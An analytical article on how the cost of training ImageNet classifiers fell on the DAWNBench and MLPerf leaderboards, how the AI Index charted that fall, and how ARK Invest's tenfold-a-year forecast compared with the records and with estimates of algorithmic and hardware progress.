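# Falling ImageNet training costs in the forecasts of the AI Index and ARK Invest

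## What did the AI Index measure when it charted the cost of training on ImageNet?

ImageNet is a large public set of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, programs that name the main object in a picture. Between 2017 and 2021, the lowest recorded cost of training a classifier to a set accuracy on ImageNet fell from about $1,100 to under $5. The AI Index, a yearly report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University, charted the fall. ARK Invest, a US fund manager, drew on the same benchmark data when it argued that AI training costs drop roughly tenfold a year. Both the chart and the argument rest on a handful of contest entries, so they depend on what the contest counted as a cost.

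Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators created ImageNet in 2009, and it holds over 14 million images, according to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019). In the standard task, a program has to pick the right label for an image from 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the program's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its five best guesses.

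These programs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Coleman, Kang and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*. The training program feeds the network a small random batch of examples, adjusts the weights, and moves on to the next batch. One pass through all 1.2 million training photographs is an epoch, and the ImageNet entries they tabulated needed between 63 and 82 epochs. During training, developers test the network on photographs kept out of the training set. These cost benchmarks usually use ResNet-50, a 50-layer network design from 2015.

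The AI Index took most of the figures for its cost charts from DAWNBench, a public contest that the Stanford DAWN research project ran from 2017 to 2020. It did not train any of these networks itself for the charts.

### The DAWNBench rule

Earlier benchmarks mostly timed only part of training, such as one batch. In *DAWNBench*, Coleman, Narayanan and colleagues objected that many tricks speed up each batch but make the network learn less from it, so that training as a whole takes longer or never reaches a good result. They therefore required every ImageNet entry to reach 93% top-5 accuracy on the held-out photographs, and let entrants choose their own network, software and chips.

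The contest ranked entries separately by time and by cost. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* page defines cost as the total spent on public cloud machines to train a classifier to the target. In practice, that is the length of one run multiplied by the rental price. One of the first entries ran for 244 hours and cost $1,112.64, or $4.56 an hour.

The listed costs are rental prices. Coleman and Narayanan's rules called for reserved machines and barred "spot" machines, the spare capacity that cloud companies sell at fluctuating rates. NVIDIA's slides *ImageNet in 18 minutes using public cloud* put the spot discount at 66%, so a patient buyer could have paid well under the listed figures throughout. Google set the 2018 cost record on its own cloud, and Alibaba set the 2020 record on its own, so those entries record the companies' prices rather than their costs of providing the computing. Entries on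 hardware without a public price, including some of the fastest, have no dollar figure.

More importantly, the rule counts only the cost of one successful run. Coleman and Kang's team reran the leading entries and found that several did not reach the accuracy target every time, particularly those that began training on shrunken images and gradually enlarged them. If a recipe succeeds in half of its runs, someone who repeats it until it works will pay twice the listed cost on average. The listed cost also excludes the search for good settings and the work of collecting and labelling the photographs. Google, NVIDIA and Intel had teams of engineers tune their entries to the two benchmarks that Coleman and Kang's team studied, and the listed cost includes neither the trial runs nor the salaries.

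Because of these omissions, every point in the series underestimates the cost of a development project. The omissions probably also make the fall look steeper than it was. Stanford DAWN built the first entries from standard public code, whereas later ones came from specialists competing for a record, so the unpriced effort likely grew over time. The counterargument is that this effort is needed only once. Every ImageNet entrant in the original contest published its code, and anyone who copied a finished recipe could train a classifier for about the listed price.

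The measure held up reasonably well to other checks. Coleman and colleagues found that the time to reach the target had a coefficient of variation (the spread between repeated runs, relative to their average) of at most 12.2%, which is small compared with a hundredfold fall. To check whether entrants had tuned their networks to the test photographs, they also collected 2,864 new images from Flickr. The contest entries scored between 91.3% and 92.6% top-5 on these, close to the 92.2% of an ordinary ResNet-50, so the cheap networks were about as accurate as a normal one.

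In *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning*, the benchmark's organisers at Stanford DAWN plotted how long several networks took to reach accuracy thresholds from 90% to 93%, including some networks they had tuned to reach 91% or 92% as fast as possible. They concluded that the choice of threshold is critical. Tuning a network for a lower threshold can stop it from ever reaching a higher one. A contest with a different threshold would have had different winners and different prices, and there is no reason to assume that costs would have fallen at the same rate.

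By the end of the series, 93% was also a low bar, so the dollar figures track the cost of an increasingly ordinary result. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) gives top-5 accuracy as 94.9% for a single human annotator and 98.8% for the best systems of the time.

### The dollar series

The first four figures below come from Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training*, the contest's full leaderboard, and the last comes from the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*.

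| Date | Cost of one run | Training time | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | $2,323.39 | 13 days 11 hours | One Amazon machine, 4 M60 chips | Stanford DAWN |
| October 2017 | $1,112.64 | 10 days 4 hours | One Amazon machine, 8 K80 chips | Stanford DAWN |
| September 2018 | $12.60 | 2 hours 45 minutes | One Google Cloud TPU (Google's own AI chip) | Stanford DAWN |
| March 2020 | $7.43 | 22 minutes | One Alibaba Cloud machine | Stanford DAWN |
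| 2021 | $4.59 | Not given | Not given | AI Index |

Stanford DAWN submitted both October 2017 runs itself, as baselines for others to beat. Both runs used ResNet-152, which is deeper and slower than the ResNet-50 used in the 2018 and 2020 records. Entrants had to reach the same score but could change the network, which is one of several reasons the cost fell.

Most of the fall came early. An entry from January 2018 cost $358.22 and one from March cost $82.07. When the first round closed in April, *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018) reported a best price of $58.53 for ResNet-50 and $49.30 for AmoebaNet-D, a network that Google had found by automated search. Google then cut the record to $12.60 in September, bringing the total fall to a factor of 88 in eleven months. Nobody beat that record for the next year and a half, and by 2021 the cost had fallen only by a further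 factor of 2.7, to $4.59.

### What each edition charted

The AI Index initially charted training time rather than cost. The technical performance chapter of the AI Index (2018) plotted times taken from research papers, which fell from about an hour in June 2017 to about four minutes in November 2018, a sixteenfold improvement. The editors credited both better algorithms and spending on infrastructure, and described the metric as a proxy for how quickly "well-resourced actors" could train large networks. That description suits a measure of speed and does not imply that training had become cheap.

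The AI Index added training cost in 2019, using DAWNBench as its source. That year's report traced the fall in cost from $2,323, for a run that took over 13 days, to slightly over $12, for a run in September 2018. It treated training time and cost together as a sign of how mature the infrastructure for developing AI had become.

The 2021 AI Index again used DAWNBench but started from the other October 2017 run, which cost around $1,100, and ended at $7.43, a fall of "around 150 times". It attributed the fall to better algorithms and cheaper cloud computing. The $1,112.64 run is the right starting point for a chart of the lowest available cost, because it was the cheaper of two entries from the same month. Measured to the same $12.60, the cost fell by a factor of 184 from the 2019 edition's starting point and by a factor of 88 from the 2021 edition's.

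The 2022 edition extended the line to $4.59. It needed a new source because Stanford DAWN had stopped accepting entries on 27 March 2020 in favour of MLPerf, an industry benchmark it had helped create. MLPerf ranks systems by training time, not cost. According to the appendix of the 2022 AI Index, Deepak Narayanan, one of DAWNBench's creators, collected the cost data for the latest MLPerf entries by hand.

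The DAWNBench and MLPerf prices are not for exactly the same thing. MLPerf entrants have to use a set network and training algorithm, with some freedom over the settings, so the 2021 figure excludes savings that DAWNBench entrants could make by switching to another network. MLPerf's accuracy target is also a top-1 score, 74.9% in the first round, although the AI Index labelled its chart with the old 93% top-5 target. The two targets are close. A Google entry to DAWNBench that scored 93.03% top-5 had a top-1 accuracy of 76.01%. The difference in targets is unlikely to account for much of the drop from $7.43 to $4.59.

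The 2022 edition also contains an arithmetic error. It gives the fall as $1,112.6 to $4.59 and calls it "a factor of 223", a number that InfoQ (2022) repeated, but dividing the first figure by the second gives 242. A final cost of $4.99 would give 223, so the error may come from a misread digit or an earlier draft of the data. The difference is small compared with the fall itself, but anyone who uses 223 to calculate the final cost will get a figure that is not in the chart.

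The headline finding of the same edition is a much smaller fall. Stanford HAI's *The 2022 AI Index Report* (2022), the summary page from the institute that houses the AI Index, puts the fall in cost since 2018 at 63.6%, which matches the drop from $12.60 to $4.59. The factor of 242 comes from the same line on the same chart, but its count starts eleven months earlier. Stanford HAI concluded that lower costs and faster training favour wider commercial use of AI, and either figure would support that conclusion.

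### Training time and training cost

Every edition that charted cost also charted training time, but under ideal conditions the two would be independent. If ten machines did a job in a tenth of the time, and the cloud company billed by the second, the job would cost the same however fast it ran. Training time would then reflect how many machines the entrant was willing to rent at once.

Real systems do worse than that. Alibaba's record run of March 2020 took 21 minutes 38 seconds on one machine and cost $7.43. With sixteen of the same machines, the company finished in 2 minutes 38 seconds, which set the contest's speed record, and paid $14.42. Sixteen times the hardware made training only about eight times faster, so the cost nearly doubled. A team that included the fast.ai researcher Jeremy Howard had gained even less from extra machines in September 2018. Its entry on eight Amazon machines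 took 18 minutes 53 seconds and cost $61.63, while its entry on sixteen was only 47 seconds faster and cost $118.07. Coleman and colleagues attributed the loss to the time that machines working together spend exchanging data, which can be more than half of the total, and to the larger batches that keep them all busy, which require more epochs of training.

MLPerf's speed records show how far the two measures can drift apart. The best ImageNet time fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020, as the 2021 AI Index reported, and over the same period the number of chips in the winning system rose from 640 to 4,096. Multiplying chips by minutes gives a rough measure of the hardware used:

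- December 2018: 640 chips × 6.2 minutes ≈ 3,970 chip-minutes
- July 2020: 4,096 chips × 0.78 minutes ≈ 3,210 chip-minutes

Training time fell by 87%, and chip-minutes fell by about a fifth. The record in between, from June 2019, used 1,024 chips for 1.3 minutes, or about 1,330 chip-minutes, so the 2020 winner used more than twice as many chip-minutes to finish half a minute sooner. Chip-minutes are not prices, since chips from different years and makers differ in cost, but they do show that a faster record is not necessarily cheaper. By 2021 the best time was down to 13.8 seconds. The 2022 AI Index attributed the general speed-up across MLPerf's tasks to stronger hardware systems, with the winners using about seven times as many chips on average as in 2018.

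The time series is also inconsistent, most seriously in the 2019 edition, which reported that training time on public clouds fell from about three hours in October 2017 to about 88 seconds in July 2019. Both endpoints are unreliable. The same edition's page on cost shows that the October 2017 entries took ten and thirteen days, and the three-hour figure fits an April 2018 entry by fast.ai and a group of students. The 88-second figure comes from MLPerf and refers to a top-1 target, while the rest of the line uses DAWNBench's top-5 target, a difference disclosed in a note under the chart. The 88 seconds is itself doubtful, because the 2021 edition gives the best MLPerf time of mid-2019 as 1.3 minutes, or 78 seconds. Someone may have read 1.28 minutes as one minute and 28 seconds.

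## How did ARK Invest arrive at a tenfold fall per year, and did its forecast hold?

The AI Index used results from the DAWNBench contest to report how far the cost of training on ImageNet had fallen. ARK Invest used the same results to calculate that the cost was falling tenfold per year, and projected that it would reach $1 by the end of 2020. This forecast was much too low. The record was $7.43 when DAWNBench closed in March 2020, and the AI Index's figure for 2021 was still $4.59.

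ARK is a privately held investment adviser that earns advisory fees on its clients' money. It specialises in what ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2021* (2021) calls "disruptive innovation", and it sells funds that invest in the technologies it makes forecasts about. One copy of ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2023* (2023) opens with a notice from a promoter, Resolute Investment Managers, which receives 25% of ARK's fees from any client it refers. The slides that contain the forecasts therefore also serve as sales material, which is a good reason to check their arithmetic.

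### The claim of 2020

ARK has published its forecasts in a yearly slide deck since 2017. The chapter on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) in ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2020*, dated 6 February 2020, put the fall in training cost at 100-fold "in roughly two years". James Wang, the ARK analyst who wrote that chapter, gave more detail three months later in *The Cost of AI Training is Improving* (2020). He put the cost of training a network like ResNet-50 on a public cloud at about $1,000 in 2017 and about $10 in 2019. That is a tenfold fall per year, and another year at the same rate would bring the cost to $1 in 2020. A blogger, afairless (2021), linked to the article on ARK's site and quoted the $1 forecast in *What I Read* on 9 January 2021, just after its deadline had passed.

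Both ARK documents cite DAWNBench directly for the costs. The AI Index used the same source, so its chart is not independent support for ARK's rate. VentureBeat's report on the article suggested that ARK's findings came from a study by the AI company OpenAI, but ARK used OpenAI's data for a separate chart of how much compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) the leading models need.

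ARK's two prices are fair roundings of entries in the DAWNBench contest, but the 2019 date is misleading. The only record that fits "about $10" in 2019 is Google's $12.60, which was set in September 2018 and was still the lowest price in 2019. By dating the price to 2019, Wang spread eleven months of progress over two years and hid the lack of progress that followed.

### The annual factor depends on the window

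The annual factor is the number by which the cost is divided each year. To find it, divide the starting cost by the final cost and take the root for the number of years between them. With the records from the previous section, the results are:

| Window | Total fall | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 to September 2018 | 88-fold in 11 months | about 133 |
| October 2017 to October 2019 | 88-fold in 24 months | 9.4 |
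| October 2017 to March 2020 | 150-fold in 29 months | 7.9 |
| October 2017 to 2021 | 242-fold in about 4 years | about 4 |
| September 2018 to March 2020 | 1.7-fold in 18 months | 1.4 |
| September 2018 to 2021 | 2.7-fold in about 3 years | about 1.4 |

ARK got its tenfold rate by rounding up the rate in the second row. The figure is correct as an average, but the cost never fell at close to that pace for long. The record low fell by $1,105 between October 2017 and March 2020, and about $1,100 of that drop came in the first eleven months.

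The starting point matters just as much. Measured over two years from the January 2018 entry of $358 to the same $12.60, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 per year, so starting three months later nearly halves the rate. If ARK had started from the other October 2017 baseline, $2,323, it would have found a factor of 13.6. Because the annual rate ranges from about 5 to 14 depending on the first entry, it is a weak basis for even a one-year forecast.

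### The $1 forecast

Alibaba had already set the $7.43 record when Wang's article appeared in May 2020. To reach $1 by December, the cost would have had to fall more than sevenfold in the nine months after that record, though it had fallen only 1.7-fold in the eighteen months before it. At the slower pace, the cost would have reached $1 around the end of 2025.

DAWNBench had closed by December 2020, so there is no contest price for that month. A careful buyer could probably have beaten the listed record, but not by enough to meet ARK's forecast. The 66% discount that NVIDIA quoted for spare cloud capacity would have cut $7.43 to about $2.50, and the 2021 figure of $4.59 to about $1.60.

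The best defence of ARK is that the later records understate how far the cost could have fallen. No contest rewarded the cheapest run after March 2020, and engineers might well have got below $4.59 if one had. But several large companies had just begun competing on price during the early fall, and their arrival explains part of the 88-fold drop. If changes in effort explain the slowdown, they also explain much of the rate that ARK projected forward.

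### "50 times Moore's law"

Wang's main claim was that training costs were improving at 50 times the pace of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The article does not show the calculation, but dividing a 100-fold fall in cost over two years by a twofold increase in transistors over the same period gives the same number.

That is a ratio of two totals, and it changes with the period. After one year at the same rates it would be about 7, and after four years it would be 2,500. A comparison of pace needs a measure that stays the same however long one waits, such as doublings per year:

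- Tenfold a year is log₂(10), or about 3.3 doublings per year.
- Moore's law is 0.5 doublings per year.
- The ratio is about 6.6.

The compute used to train leading models had also grown tenfold a year, which Wang called "five times the rate of Moore's Law" elsewhere in the same article. Wang probably divided ten by two, which ignores the fact that Moore's doubling takes two years. The article therefore describes the same yearly rate as both 50 times and 5 times Moore's law, and the headline uses 50, which is further from 6.6.

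From September 2018 to March 2020, the record-low cost of training on ImageNet fell by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. ARK Invest gave the same figure for the historical cost decline under Moore's law in a 2022 article on AI chips. The training cost had therefore been falling at roughly the pace of Moore's law for a year and a half when ARK published its claim of a tenfold fall per year.

### ARK's later rates

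ARK dropped the tenfold rate within nine months. In its 2021 edition, dated 26 January, it put the decline in training costs at 37% a year, an annual factor of 1.6. Over five years, a tenfold yearly fall would reduce a $1,000 cost to one cent, while a 37% yearly fall would reduce it to about $100. The deep learning chapter did not mention the $1 forecast or explain the change, but the notes cite a new data source, work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI, in place of DAWNBench. According to the same notes, actual costs could be up to ten times lower than those charted, because of software tuning and cheaper privately owned hardware.

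The rate then climbed again:

| Date | ARK's rate | Annual factor | What is being trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Tenfold a year | 10 | Image classifier |
| January 2021 | 37% a year | 1.6 | AI models in general |
| 2022 | Halving every nine months | 2.5 | Neural networks in general |
| January 2023 | 70% a year | 3.3 | Language model at the level of GPT-3 |
| January 2025 | 75% a year | 4 | AI models in general |
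| March 2026 | 75% a year | 4 | Neural networks in general |

The 2022 rate comes from a thread in which ARK Invest announced that year's edition of *Big Ideas* and expected the halving to continue through 2030. For 2025, Frank Downing, one of ARK's research directors, gave the 75% rate in the newsletter that opens with Korus's *Starlink Is Riding Down Wright's Law's Cost Curve* (2025), and referred readers to the 2024 edition for details. The 2026 figure comes from ForkLog's *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays hitting $1.5trn by 2030*. ARK's chief executive, Cathie Wood, also spoke of training costs "down 75 percent" at a panel in May 2026, according to the transcript of Milken Institute's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (2026).

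A factor of 4 matches the average for the ImageNet series from 2017 to 2021, but this looks like a coincidence. The ImageNet average combines one year of steep decline with three years of slow decline, and ARK was by then tracking the cost of training a different kind of model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a language model, which learns from text and produces text. In its 2023 edition, ARK wrote that the cost of training a model to GPT-3's level had fallen from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. That is a factor of 10.2 in two years, or 3.2 a year, close to the stated 70% decline.

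This example is much harder to check than the ImageNet series. DAWNBench had a fixed accuracy target and public entries, whereas ARK's summary does not define "GPT-3 level" or name an outside source for either price. Fortune (2024) traced the $4.6 million to an estimate by Lambda, a cloud provider. In 2020, VentureBeat had reported $12 million for the same model. Starting from $12 million would raise the annual fall in cost from 3.2-fold to 5.2-fold, a larger change than any of ARK's revisions since 2021.

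ARK Invest expected the 70% annual decline to last through 2030, according to notes for its *FYI* podcast. In its 2023 slides, the firm applied that rate to a hypothetical model with 57 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-3, trained on 720 times as many tokens (fragments of text). Training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so the model would need about 41,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. Multiplying $450,000 by 41,000 gives $18 billion, close to ARK's estimate of $17 billion for building the model at 2023 prices. ARK expected the cost to fall to $600,000 by 2030. Even over eight full years, that requires a fall of 72% a year; a steady 70% would leave the cost at $1.1 million.

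The expected fall was even larger by the 2024 edition. ARK Invest's *Expectations For Artificial Intelligence* describes training costs falling more than 40,000-fold by 2030, which would take just over seven and a half years if they fell by 75% a year.

ARK now uses Wright's law instead of a line through two points. Under this law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright found a 15% fall per doubling in early aeroplane manufacturing. For AI chips, ARK estimated a 37.5% fall per doubling, equivalent to 48% a year since 2014. Those two figures are consistent only if cumulative output doubled about 1.4 times a year. If output grows more slowly in future, costs will fall more slowly too, so any yearly rate derived this way depends on a forecast of how much the industry will build.

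### From cheaper training to $30 trillion

ARK was ultimately interested in training costs because of what they implied for share prices. Wang starts from the tenfold yearly fall in training cost and an even steeper fall in the cost of running trained models, then compares AI with chips. Transistor counts doubled every year in the first decade of Moore's law and about every two years afterwards. Wang reasons that if technologies improve fastest when they are young, AI must be in "very early days", with perhaps decades of slower growth ahead. AI had added about $1 trillion to the value of the world's stock markets, and ARK expected it to add $30 trillion by 2037.

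The article's opening premise was out of date because the ImageNet record had barely changed since September 2018. Its figures for the cost of running models are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Wang wrote that the cost of classifying a billion images fell from $10,000 to $0.03 in two years, a factor of more than 300,000, but later summarized the declines in both training and running costs as "10-100x".

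The inference that a rapid fall in cost means AI is in its early days rests on one precedent, Moore's law, which slowed by half after its first decade. A rapid fall can also mean that engineers are making easy savings that nobody had bothered with before, and the ImageNet series fits that explanation at least as well. Its rate of decline dropped from about 7 halvings a year to 0.5, a fourteenfold slowdown, within a year of the first entries. Later progress suggests that AI was in its early days in 2020, but the price of training an image classifier doesn't show that.

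ARK Invest based its $30 trillion forecast for deep learning on a comparison with the internet, not on the cost data. It credited the internet with $10 trillion of market value over two decades and believed that deep learning would have three times the impact, but the slides don't show how it arrived at that multiple. A year later, ARK Invest had raised its estimate of the internet's contribution to $13 trillion, doubled its estimate of the value already created by deep learning to $2 trillion, and cut the factor by which training costs fall each year from 10 to 1.6, but its forecast was still $30 trillion.

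This depends mostly on how much of the benefit AI companies can keep. Competition tends to pass lower costs on to customers, and Downing conceded in the Korus newsletter that much of the value from cheaper language models would probably go to users through lower prices and better performance. ARK stated its assumption in 2023, in a passage reproduced in Fuller Treacy Money's *Big Ideas 2023*. It estimated that AI software could be worth up to $90 trillion in 2030 if vendors captured 10% of the value their products created.

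It is unclear whether they can capture that much, and the history of telecoms is discouraging. At the Milken Institute panel, the analyst Benedict Evans, who covered telecoms companies around 2000, recalled that the companies spent 15% to 20% of their revenue on infrastructure for the next 25 years. Data use rose many thousands of times, but most of their share prices never returned to their 2000 levels.

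## How much of the fall came from algorithms, chips and cloud prices?

Most of the 88-fold fall in DAWNBench's first year came from engineers making better use of methods and chips that already existed. At the pace OpenAI measured, new algorithms would explain a factor of about 1.6, and cuts in rental prices explain about as little. The cost of a training run depends on three quantities:

cost = operations needed ÷ operations achieved per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

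Algorithmic efficiency determines how many operations a training run needs. The number performed per hour is the chip's top speed multiplied by the share of that speed the software uses. The dollar cost combines these with the chip's hourly rent, so it falls by half if the run needs half the operations, the chip is twice as fast at the same rent, or the rent is halved.

### Counting operations instead of dollars

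Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, excluded chips and prices by counting only operations. They measured how few training operations later networks needed to match the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. They mostly trained public versions of well-known networks with standard settings, and calculated the total by multiplying operations per image by images per epoch and the number of epochs needed.

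AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations to process an image and trained for 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needs 0.39 billion and matched AlexNet's accuracy after 4 epochs. With 22 times fewer passes over the data and 2 times fewer operations per image, training took 44 times less compute than it had seven years earlier. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed halved every 16 months. In its summary of their study, *AI and Efficiency*, OpenAI compared this 44-fold improvement with an 11-fold improvement from Moore's law, which it took to mean that the dollar cost of an operation halves every two years.

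The gain depended on both the number of epochs and the operations per image, which did not always fall together. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but 2.6 times as many operations per image, for a net 4.3-fold gain. The first ShuffleNet achieved a 21-fold gain, mainly by cutting the operations per image.

The 44-fold gain depends on how the original AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and had training stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the training schedule of every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4. But the later networks were designed for higher accuracy, and tuning them for AlexNet's level could only have increased the gain. I'd still trust the rate more than the total, because a 30-fold gain over seven years means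 the compute required halved every 17 months instead of every 16.

Hernandez and Brown's second, rougher comparison, at the level of ResNet-50, is more relevant to DAWNBench because ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9% is almost exactly the contest's target. They found a tenfold gain in four years and gave the halving time as 17 months. A tenfold gain in four years is in fact a halving every 14 months, but the difference is negligible over eleven months.

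### Splitting the 88-fold fall

Better algorithms halved the number of operations needed every 17 months, which is a reduction by a factor of 2^(11/17), or about 1.6, in eleven months. Dividing the 88-fold fall by this leaves a factor of about 56 for everything else.

Part of the 56-fold fall came from an inefficient first entry. The $1,112.64 run trained ResNet-152, which needs about three times as many operations per image as ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 had been available since 2015. It also ran on K80 chips, which ARK Invest (2022) dates to 2014. Later entrants replaced both the model and the chips, so several years of earlier progress appeared in the series within a few months.

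The starting price may also be wrong. Dividing cost by running time gives $4.56 an hour for the K80 machine and $7.20 for the M60 machine used in the other October 2017 run. Amazon's list prices at the time were the other way round, so the leaderboard probably swapped them. With the prices corrected, the M60 run would be the cheaper of the two, at about $1,470, and the fall to $12.60 would be 117-fold. The AI Index and ARK both relied on the leaderboard's prices.

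The causes are easier to separate when comparing entries that used the same type of machine, because the chip is the same. The hourly prices below are the costs on Stanford DAWN's leaderboard divided by the running times.

| Date | Machine | Running time | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Amazon, 8 V100 chips | 14.6 hours | $24.48 | $358.22 |
| April 2018 | Amazon, 8 V100 chips | 3.0 hours | $24.48 | $72.40 |
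| February 2019 | Amazon, 8 V100 chips | 1.7 hours | $24.48 | $42.66 |
| March 2018 | Google Cloud TPU | 12.4 hours | $6.60 | $82.07 |
| April 2018 | Google Cloud TPU | 8.9 hours | $6.60 | $58.53 |
| September 2018 | Google Cloud TPU | 2.7 hours | $4.60 | $12.60 |

On the Amazon machine, the cost fell 8.4-fold in thirteen months with no change in chip or price. On Google's, it fell 6.5-fold in six months. A price cut accounts for a factor of 1.4 and shorter running time for a factor of 4.5. Some of this came from a software update alone. The contest's organisers at Stanford DAWN reported that moving to a newer version of TensorFlow, the software that runs the training, made Google's ResNet-50 run 1.4 times faster between March and April.

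The April 2018 Amazon entry came from fast.ai, and *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018) describes how the team did it. They began training on images 128 pixels wide and enlarged them later. The smaller images needed fewer operations because they had about a third as many pixels as the usual 224-pixel images. The team also used half-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers with fewer digits. Few people had managed to train networks this way. It raised the number of operations per hour by letting the team use the V100's fastest circuits, called tensor cores, which work only with half-precision data.

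Using smaller images counts as an algorithmic gain, but Hernandez and Brown's rate would not capture it because they used standard training recipes. The factor of 1.6 is therefore what algorithms would have contributed at their usual pace, which is probably less than they contributed in the contest. The running times alone are not enough to determine how much less.

Stanford DAWN analyzed the first round and found that all the entries it examined "severely underutilize" their chips, which left a lot of capacity to recover. ImageNet entries on GPUs (graphics chips such as the V100) ran at as little as a tenth of peak speed, and the team suspected that the V100 entries were not fully using the tensor cores. Google's TPU did better, reaching 45% of peak on ResNet-50.

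That 45% also limits what fuller use of the chip can explain. If Google's April entry ran at about that level, perfect use of the chip would have made it 2.2 times faster, but the September entry was 3.2 times faster. The rest must have come from needing fewer operations. Savings from fuller use also run out, since a chip running at 10% of its peak can become at most ten times cheaper to use this way. That is a good reason not to extend the early DAWNBench rate into the future.

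### ARK's factors of 16 and 8

In the 2020 article that forecast a $1 training run, Wang gave ARK's estimate that hardware had improved performance 16-fold in three years, and that newer software and training methods had added a further 8-fold on the same hardware. Together these gains make a 128-fold improvement, which is close to the 100-fold fall in cost and so seems to explain it.

Wang did not list the entries behind these factors, but three runs on the leaderboard fit them. The K80 run took 244 hours, the first V100 run took 14.6 hours, and the February 2019 run took 1.7 hours, so training time fell by a factor of 16.7 and then 8.4. If ARK used these entries, its hardware factor is too high, because the first V100 run also replaced the K80 run's ResNet-152 with the much lighter ResNet-50.

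Both factors also measure speed, and the faster machine cost far more to rent. In the step where running time fell 16.7-fold, the listed cost fell only 3.1-fold, or 4.9-fold with Amazon's prices corrected. Over the whole sequence, the listed cost fell 26-fold, not 128-fold. ARK Invest's 2022 article on AI chips also estimated that the V100 did 12 times the work of the K80, but that the cost of a given amount of work, counting purchase price, power and cooling, fell only about 7-fold over four years of chip development.

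OpenAI's figures give a steadier long-run rate. A 44-fold gain from algorithms and an 11-fold gain from chips together cut costs 484-fold over seven years, or by a factor of about 2.4 a year, compared with ARK's 10. The chip figure is an assumption based on Moore's law, and AI chips may have improved faster. If the cost of AI computing instead fell 48% a year, as ARK later estimated, the annual factor rises to about 3.3. Neither figure includes fuller use of the chips or changes in cloud providers' margins, so actual costs could fall faster for a while. For a forecast of several years, I think an annual factor between 2.4 and 3.3 was much better supported in 2020 than 10.

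ARK's January 2021 rate of decline, 37% a year, may have been too low. Algorithmic progress that halves the compute needed every 16 months would by itself cut costs by 41% a year, so ARK's figure seems to leave little or no room for gains from better chips.

### What a cloud price measures

DAWNBench's list prices are only a proxy for the cost of computing, because they include the cloud provider's margin. When Google lowered its hourly rate by 30% between its April and September entries, it may have found a cheaper way to run its chips or accepted a smaller profit to attract customers. Either would count as progress in the contest. Google and Alibaba also gained from good results. Alibaba Cloud advertised its 2020 wins as proof of "the world's fastest artificial intelligence (AI) computing services".

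Prices also varied widely between providers. In April 2019, an entrant using a Microsoft Azure machine finished in 1 hour 42 minutes and paid $20.89. An entrant using Amazon's V100 machine had taken two minutes longer in February and paid $42.66. Almost all of the difference came from the hourly rent, which was $12.24 at Microsoft and $24.48 at Amazon. That August, someone trained the network for $19.00 on four consumer graphics cards rented from Lambda, a smaller provider. The run took over twelve hours.

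The listed costs also depended on the contest's pricing rule, which excluded discounted spare capacity. Howard objected that fast.ai had paid only around $25 for the run listed at $72.40. Google had the cheapest official entry at the time, at $49.30, so a different rule would have changed the winner.

There is still a good case for using cloud prices as the proxy, because anyone can look them up and they are what an outside user would pay. The alternatives are worse. ARK had to estimate what Nvidia's chips cost, because Nvidia doesn't publish its prices and charges customers different amounts. A provider's margin also doesn't affect the rate of decline if it stays the same, since it cancels when one price is divided by another. I would therefore trust cloud prices over several years and providers, but be much more careful with a single pair of entries.

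Wang noted that Amazon had not cut the rent of its V100 machines since introducing them in 2017, while the AI Index attributed the fall in training costs partly to cheaper cloud computing. They can both be right, because Wang was describing the price of an hour on one machine, and training costs depend on the price of an operation. A customer who moves from an old chip to a new one may pay several times more per hour and still pay less for the same work. The rent on the V100 machine stayed at $24.48 an hour through February 2019, while entrants kept getting more work out of each hour.

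### Faster estimates of algorithmic progress

Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months is at the slow end of the published estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate about nine months. They used published results for ImageNet classifiers, rather than retraining networks, to fit a statistical model in which accuracy depends on compute, the amount of data and the year. The year term measures how much more the same compute achieves as methods improve.

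The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so it is consistent with 16 months. It also doesn't support the view that algorithms drove the early fall in DAWNBench costs. At nine months, algorithms would explain a factor of 2.3 of the 88-fold fall, and even at four months they would explain a factor of less than 7.

Erdil and Besiroglu gave two reasons for their faster rate. First, their method picks up improvements in the software that runs networks on chips, which a count of operations leaves out. In the cost formula, this means they may have credited algorithms with some of the gain from fuller use of the hardware. Second, the rate depends on the accuracy threshold. Old networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute but may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, so an easy target makes newer methods look only slightly better.

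They estimated the halving time at several levels of top-1 accuracy:

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

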